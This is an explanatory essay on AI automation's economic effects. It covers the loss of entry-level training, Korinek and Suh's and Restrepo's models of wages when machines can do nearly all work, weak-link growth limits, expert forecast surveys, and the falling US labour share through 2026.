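Industrial robots are a precedent for automation reducing entry-level work and causing some lasting harm. Asriyan and colleagues measured which tasks robots automated in the US and found that junior tasks were more exposed than senior ones. Industries where robots mostly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, their workforces grew older, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. They calculate that robots' contribution to output was nearly offset by people leaving the labour force, so GDP hardly grew.

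The loss of entry-level training is new to the professions. Computers removed much clerical work, but law firms, banks and consultancies kept hiring many beginners because somebody still had to read the contracts and build the spreadsheets. Agents can now do much of that work. If professions stop training juniors, they lose the people who would later have checked the agents' work, whereas a factory that trained fewer machinists lost one set of skills.

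The fifth regularity, that juniors become experts by doing simpler work, has weakened so far but not broken. In the US occupations more exposed to AI, there are still almost nine jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds for every ten in 2022, and AI probably accounts for only part of the decline. The break would be complete only if experts became scarce, which would not show up until the early or mid-2030s. An earlier warning would be unusually fast pay growth for people with five to eight years' experience, as firms competed for the small number of people hired as juniors in the 2020s.

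### Ways to pay for training

Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme already refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement, according to Silicon Continent. In the earlier example, a subsidy of just over $200,000 would persuade the firm to train again after agents had taken the simple work. But Ide's theory implies that a flat payment per trainee is not enough, because it does not match juniors with the best teachers. Garicano also suggests that competitors could share the cost of training through an industry consortium. A member that poached a trained employee would then have paid part of the training cost, though firms outside the consortium could still hire its trainees without contributing.

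Juniors could also pay for their training later. Kim describes contracts under which people accept lower pay for a long period after they finish training. These would help beginners who have no savings, but the firm would need a way to keep them from leaving as soon as they were worth more elsewhere. Government loans would avoid that problem because trainees would owe the debt wherever they worked, but trainees would bear the risk that AI becomes better than they are at the skill before they have repaid the loan.

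Universities could try to bring students above AI's level before they start work. Rayo recommends teaching general principles that help people direct AI and judge its output. But formal courses teach written knowledge better than tacit knowledge, and young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge. The Swedish researchers propose internships and vocational training that includes AI, according to Örebro University. This comes closer to replacing what juniors used to learn at work. The placements would have to include some work without an agent, because the novices in *(Im)Paired Programming* produced code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

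Lodefalk and colleagues also point to a gap in social insurance. A graduate who has never had a job usually does not qualify for unemployment benefit, so may not appear in the records governments use to decide who needs help.

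## What happens to wages if machines can do nearly all work

Training juniors is worthwhile only if they will still have valuable work to do once they are trained. In the ordinary task model, people earn their living from tasks that machines cannot do, so the model is of little use for understanding an economy with no such tasks. Amodei's "general labor substitute" would create that economy. Economists who have modelled it mostly agree that labour's share of income would become very small. They disagree about wages and how long the change would take.

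### A moving limit on what machines can do

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task people can. It ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers is near the bottom, and walking over rough ground is much higher, although people find it easy. In its model, machines can do every task below a certain limit and none above it, and the limit rises as computing improves.

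Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks, such as reading a sentence or recognising an expression on a student's face, and argue that new jobs only recombine them. Writing prompts for AI, for example, involves deciding what you want, reading a result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. New jobs would therefore not protect workers once machines could do the tasks those jobs consist of.

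Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks machines can do, $K$ the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers. A machine and a worker are equally good at any task both can do. Workers earn more than machines as long as:

$$\Phi < \frac{K}{K+L}$$

With ten machines per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Beyond it, the remaining human tasks no longer occupy all the workers, so some have to compete directly with machines, and every worker's pay falls to what a machine earns. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to this economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. A wage of 1 is what workers would earn with no machines.

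| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because machines do more of the work while people concentrate on the tasks that hold production back. Once machines do about 70 per cent of the work, too many workers crowd into too few tasks. Between 70 and 90 per cent, the wage falls by three-quarters even though output grows by half. If workers differ in skill, automation overtakes them one group at a time, so a shrinking number of the most skilled could earn more and more while everyone else's wage falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

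The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but as in the ordinary task model, investors respond to automation by building more of them. If some tasks always stay out of reach, wages depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. These are the long-run results with the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations:

| Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
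|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

The 18 per cent figure is the growth rate of the stock of machines once labour no longer limits production. It depends on an assumption about how productive machines are, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. The more informative result is that faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them.

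If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people invest. Korinek and Suh simulate this using Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year version, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the five-year version, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI takes over many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth year, when investors have built enough machines to make labor scarce again.

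But the hopeful cases can fail if production needs a resource in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such a resource, for example minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the machine level after 25, even at the slow pace of 1 per cent a year. This happens because the shortage of minerals keeps investors from adding machines fast enough.

### Pay tied to the price of computing power

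Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, begins where those simulations end, by assuming that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, while supplementary work includes crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

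Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work, because otherwise a fixed number of people would hold back an economy with ever more computers. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves. A person whose work AI can also do earns:

$$\text{wage} = \text{price of computing power} \times \text{amount needed to do the same work}$$

Suppose a unit of computing power earns its owner $2 an hour wherever firms use it, and AI needs 20 units to match an accountant. Employing the accountant frees those 20 units for other uses, so the accountant earns $40 an hour. If better software cuts the number of units needed to five, the accountant's pay falls to $10 an hour.

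Suppose also that AI needs 100 units of computing power to match an hour of a therapist's work, including what it needs to make up for the missing human contact. Therapists then cannot earn more than $200 an hour, the cost of that computing power. If so many people want the job that therapists earn only $50 an hour, nobody will spend $200 to replace them. In Restrepo's theory, some supplementary work stays human for this reason. Such jobs can last, but their pay cannot keep rising as the economy grows.

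One might expect wages to sink towards zero as computing power becomes abundant. In the model they do not, because once AI can expand every kind of bottleneck work together, an extra unit of computing power always produces as much as the last one did, and its price stops falling. Labour's share of income still shrinks. Take 1,000 workers who each earn $40 an hour by this rule:

| Units of computing power | Total pay per hour | Output per hour | Labour's share |
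|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 50% |
| 180,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | 10% |
| 1,980,000 | $40,000 | $4,000,000 | 1% |

The last row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> as of early 2023. By those estimates, eight billion brains had about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. But AI may need much less computing than a brain does for the same work, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

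Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and producing as they used to. In a competitive market, workers would already have done this. The argument covers workers as a group, so some can still lose. It also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone would have to bid against AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

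Restrepo's proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all, so it need not contradict Korinek and Suh. Workers today already benefit from many machines, and their wages could fall a long way without dropping below those of people who have none. In the first table of this section, for example, wages rise from 1.0 to 4.7 and then fall back to 1.0.

Restrepo accepts that the transition could be rough. If computing power is the scarce input, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the pace depends instead on new algorithms, a worker's pay can jump while one essential task still requires a human, then drop suddenly when AI can do that task too.

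According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. The paper calls this only an "intriguing possibility".

### The slowest task sets the pace

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, focus more on how long this would take. They assume that tasks are weak links, meaning that doing more of one cannot make up for too little of another. For example, the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 because of one faulty seal, however well its other parts worked.

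Imagine a firm that spends half its budget on writing reports and half on having people approve them. AI then makes the writing a thousand times cheaper. If $c$ is the new cost of writing relative to the old and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, the same budget produces more output by a factor of:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}c^{\,1-\sigma}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with $c$ = 0.001 | Output if writing were free |
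|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 501 times | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between two halves of a firm's work is 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in one half raises output less than fourfold. The firm then spends 97 per cent of its budget on the other half, approval. As long as approval needs people, this weak link is good for their pay, because nearly all the income goes to whoever does the slow part.

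Better machines help mainly when firms can use them for more tasks, and computing has followed this pattern so far. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines, they would have lost 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023.

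Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the entire economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in their model become infinite around 2060, at which point the model stops making sense. Even in that scenario, the explosion comes only when machines have taken over the last weak links.

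These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in which years, which they call "heroic measurement". In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that they assume automation will come too late. Growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes much of the gap between economists and AI companies to weak links.

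The arithmetic of weak links is hard to dispute, but workers benefit only while people do the tasks that limit output. If an agent could also check and approve the reports in the example, the bottleneck would disappear and people would lose their 97 per cent of the budget. The disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the last few tasks. History cannot settle that, because earlier machines never came close to doing every task.

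### If AI also does the research

The results of all these models change when AI speeds up research. In Korinek and Suh's version, new ideas make machines and people more productive, and the extra output is used to build more machines, which produce more ideas. Past a certain point, growth accelerates without limit. Wages may already have fallen to the level of machines' earnings by then, but they rise again because those earnings are rising.

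Restrepo gets faster growth without an explosion. If computing power grows at a rate $g_Q$, output grows at:

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 10 per cent a year and $\beta$ is 2, output grows by 15 per cent. Wages grow by 5 per cent, because better technology makes every hour of work more productive. Workers would get richer quickly, but their share of income would still go to zero. Growth does not explode because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build machines faster. His assumption seems too cautious if AI can also design chips and build the factories for them.

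Research also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI that proves major theorems has removed some of those links in mathematics. But a new drug still has to go through trials in patients, which take years no matter how quickly AI proposes the molecule.

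### What might stay human

Some customers prefer a person even when a machine could do the job. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep human, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They find that with enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even if machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference is so firm. He asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

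His example works for medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It works less well for a live concert or a football match, where audiences pay partly to see people perform. If people kept spending a fifth of their income on such services, labour would keep about a fifth of all income however capable machines became. That share would be much smaller than today's, but labour's income would grow with the economy, which Restrepo's wage rule does not allow. Nobody knows how much people would spend on such services if they were many times richer.

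Physical work protects people for a time because AI needs robots to do it, and building robots takes materials and factories. Neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo treats this as a permanent barrier, and Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as part of computing power.

Governments could also forbid machines to do certain work. Korinek and Suh calculate that, in their 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wages would let automation run for 14 years and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all the output it could have had. A government would find that hard to defend, especially if its neighbours had not done the same.

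On the other side, the range of tasks AI can do keeps widening, as rising scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Korinek and Suh also note that the brain's computing capacity is finite, so some finite amount of computing should be enough for anything a person can do. That is a good reason to doubt that any task will stay technically out of reach forever, though it is little guide to what automating the task would cost.

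A household that owned its share of the computing power could live well without wages, although ownership would not save jobs. Restrepo suggests paying everybody a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

### What economists and AI specialists forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and AI specialists to forecast the same quantities. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and the final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

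Every respondent gave an overall forecast and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a probability of 14 per cent on average. The table shows median forecasts for 2050 if it happens.

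| | Recent level in the survey | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

These changes are large, but much smaller than those in Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which growth reaches 18 per cent and wages collapse. The economists forecast unemployment of only 6 per cent and the AI experts 8 per cent. Most of the economists in effect expect weak links to limit what AI does to the economy. In their written explanations, they mentioned slow adoption most often, along with ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

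These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, economists typically saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1 per cent a year and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7 per cent. For the AI experts, the figures were 2.3 and 9.3 per cent. Amodei's 10 per cent is above both ranges. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives the economists' range for the share of adults in the labour force as 45.5 to 61 per cent. The low end would mean tens of millions fewer people working or looking for work.

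Karger and colleagues then tested whether economists disagree more about how capable AI will become or about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. For the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 40 per cent of the total variation in forecasts, while disagreement about how likely each level was accounted for only 0.2 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. These results contradict Tom Cunningham's earlier conclusion that the argument is mainly about how good AI will get.

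The contrast is probably too sharp. The calculation groups slow and moderate progress together, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is coming as disagreement about economics. Two people can also imagine very different machines when they read "rapid". The sample contains 121 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, and hardly any of them expect growth of 30 per cent. The finding is believable at least among economists, and it suggests that better AI alone will not bring their forecasts together. A similar panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely but made much the same economic forecasts.

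### The labour share so far

Workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.8 per cent of what those businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. That was the lowest share since the official series began in 1947. The share was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 and, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, 65 per cent in the early 1950s.

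The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series shows the labor share in the third quarter of 2026 at 1.6 per cent below its level a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier level as 53.8 per cent, which would put the latest figure at about 52.9, a fall of 0.9 percentage points and roughly twice the average annual pace since 2000. Revisions are smaller than that but not trivial. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 went from 54.1 to 53.7 per cent.

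The decline began too long ago for AI to be its main cause. GDN Online mentions weaker trade unions and globalisation as other factors. AI may have added to the recent fall, but any burst of productivity that raised profits before pay would have done the same.

If the labour share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would lose 10 to 11 percentage points by 2050. The economists in the survey forecast almost the same fall with rapid progress in AI. For the share to fall to 40 per cent, as the AI experts forecast, it would have to decline about one and a half times as fast. Either the economists expect the older causes of the decline to fade, or they expect machines that outperform people at most tasks to have surprisingly little effect on the labour share.

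The sixth regularity, that labour keeps a large share of income, has therefore weakened but still holds. The share is at the bottom of its historical range and still falling, but workers receive more than half of output. In Korinek and Suh's model, the share falls both while wages are rising and after they stop rising, so a falling share does not show that wages are about to collapse. Pay after inflation is the better signal. Hourly compensation rose by 1.3 per cent more than prices during 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but hourly wages rose more slowly than prices in the year to November 2026. High inflation can explain one such year, but several years of falling real pay alongside fast growth in output would be much harder to explain unless machines were competing with people for most of their work.
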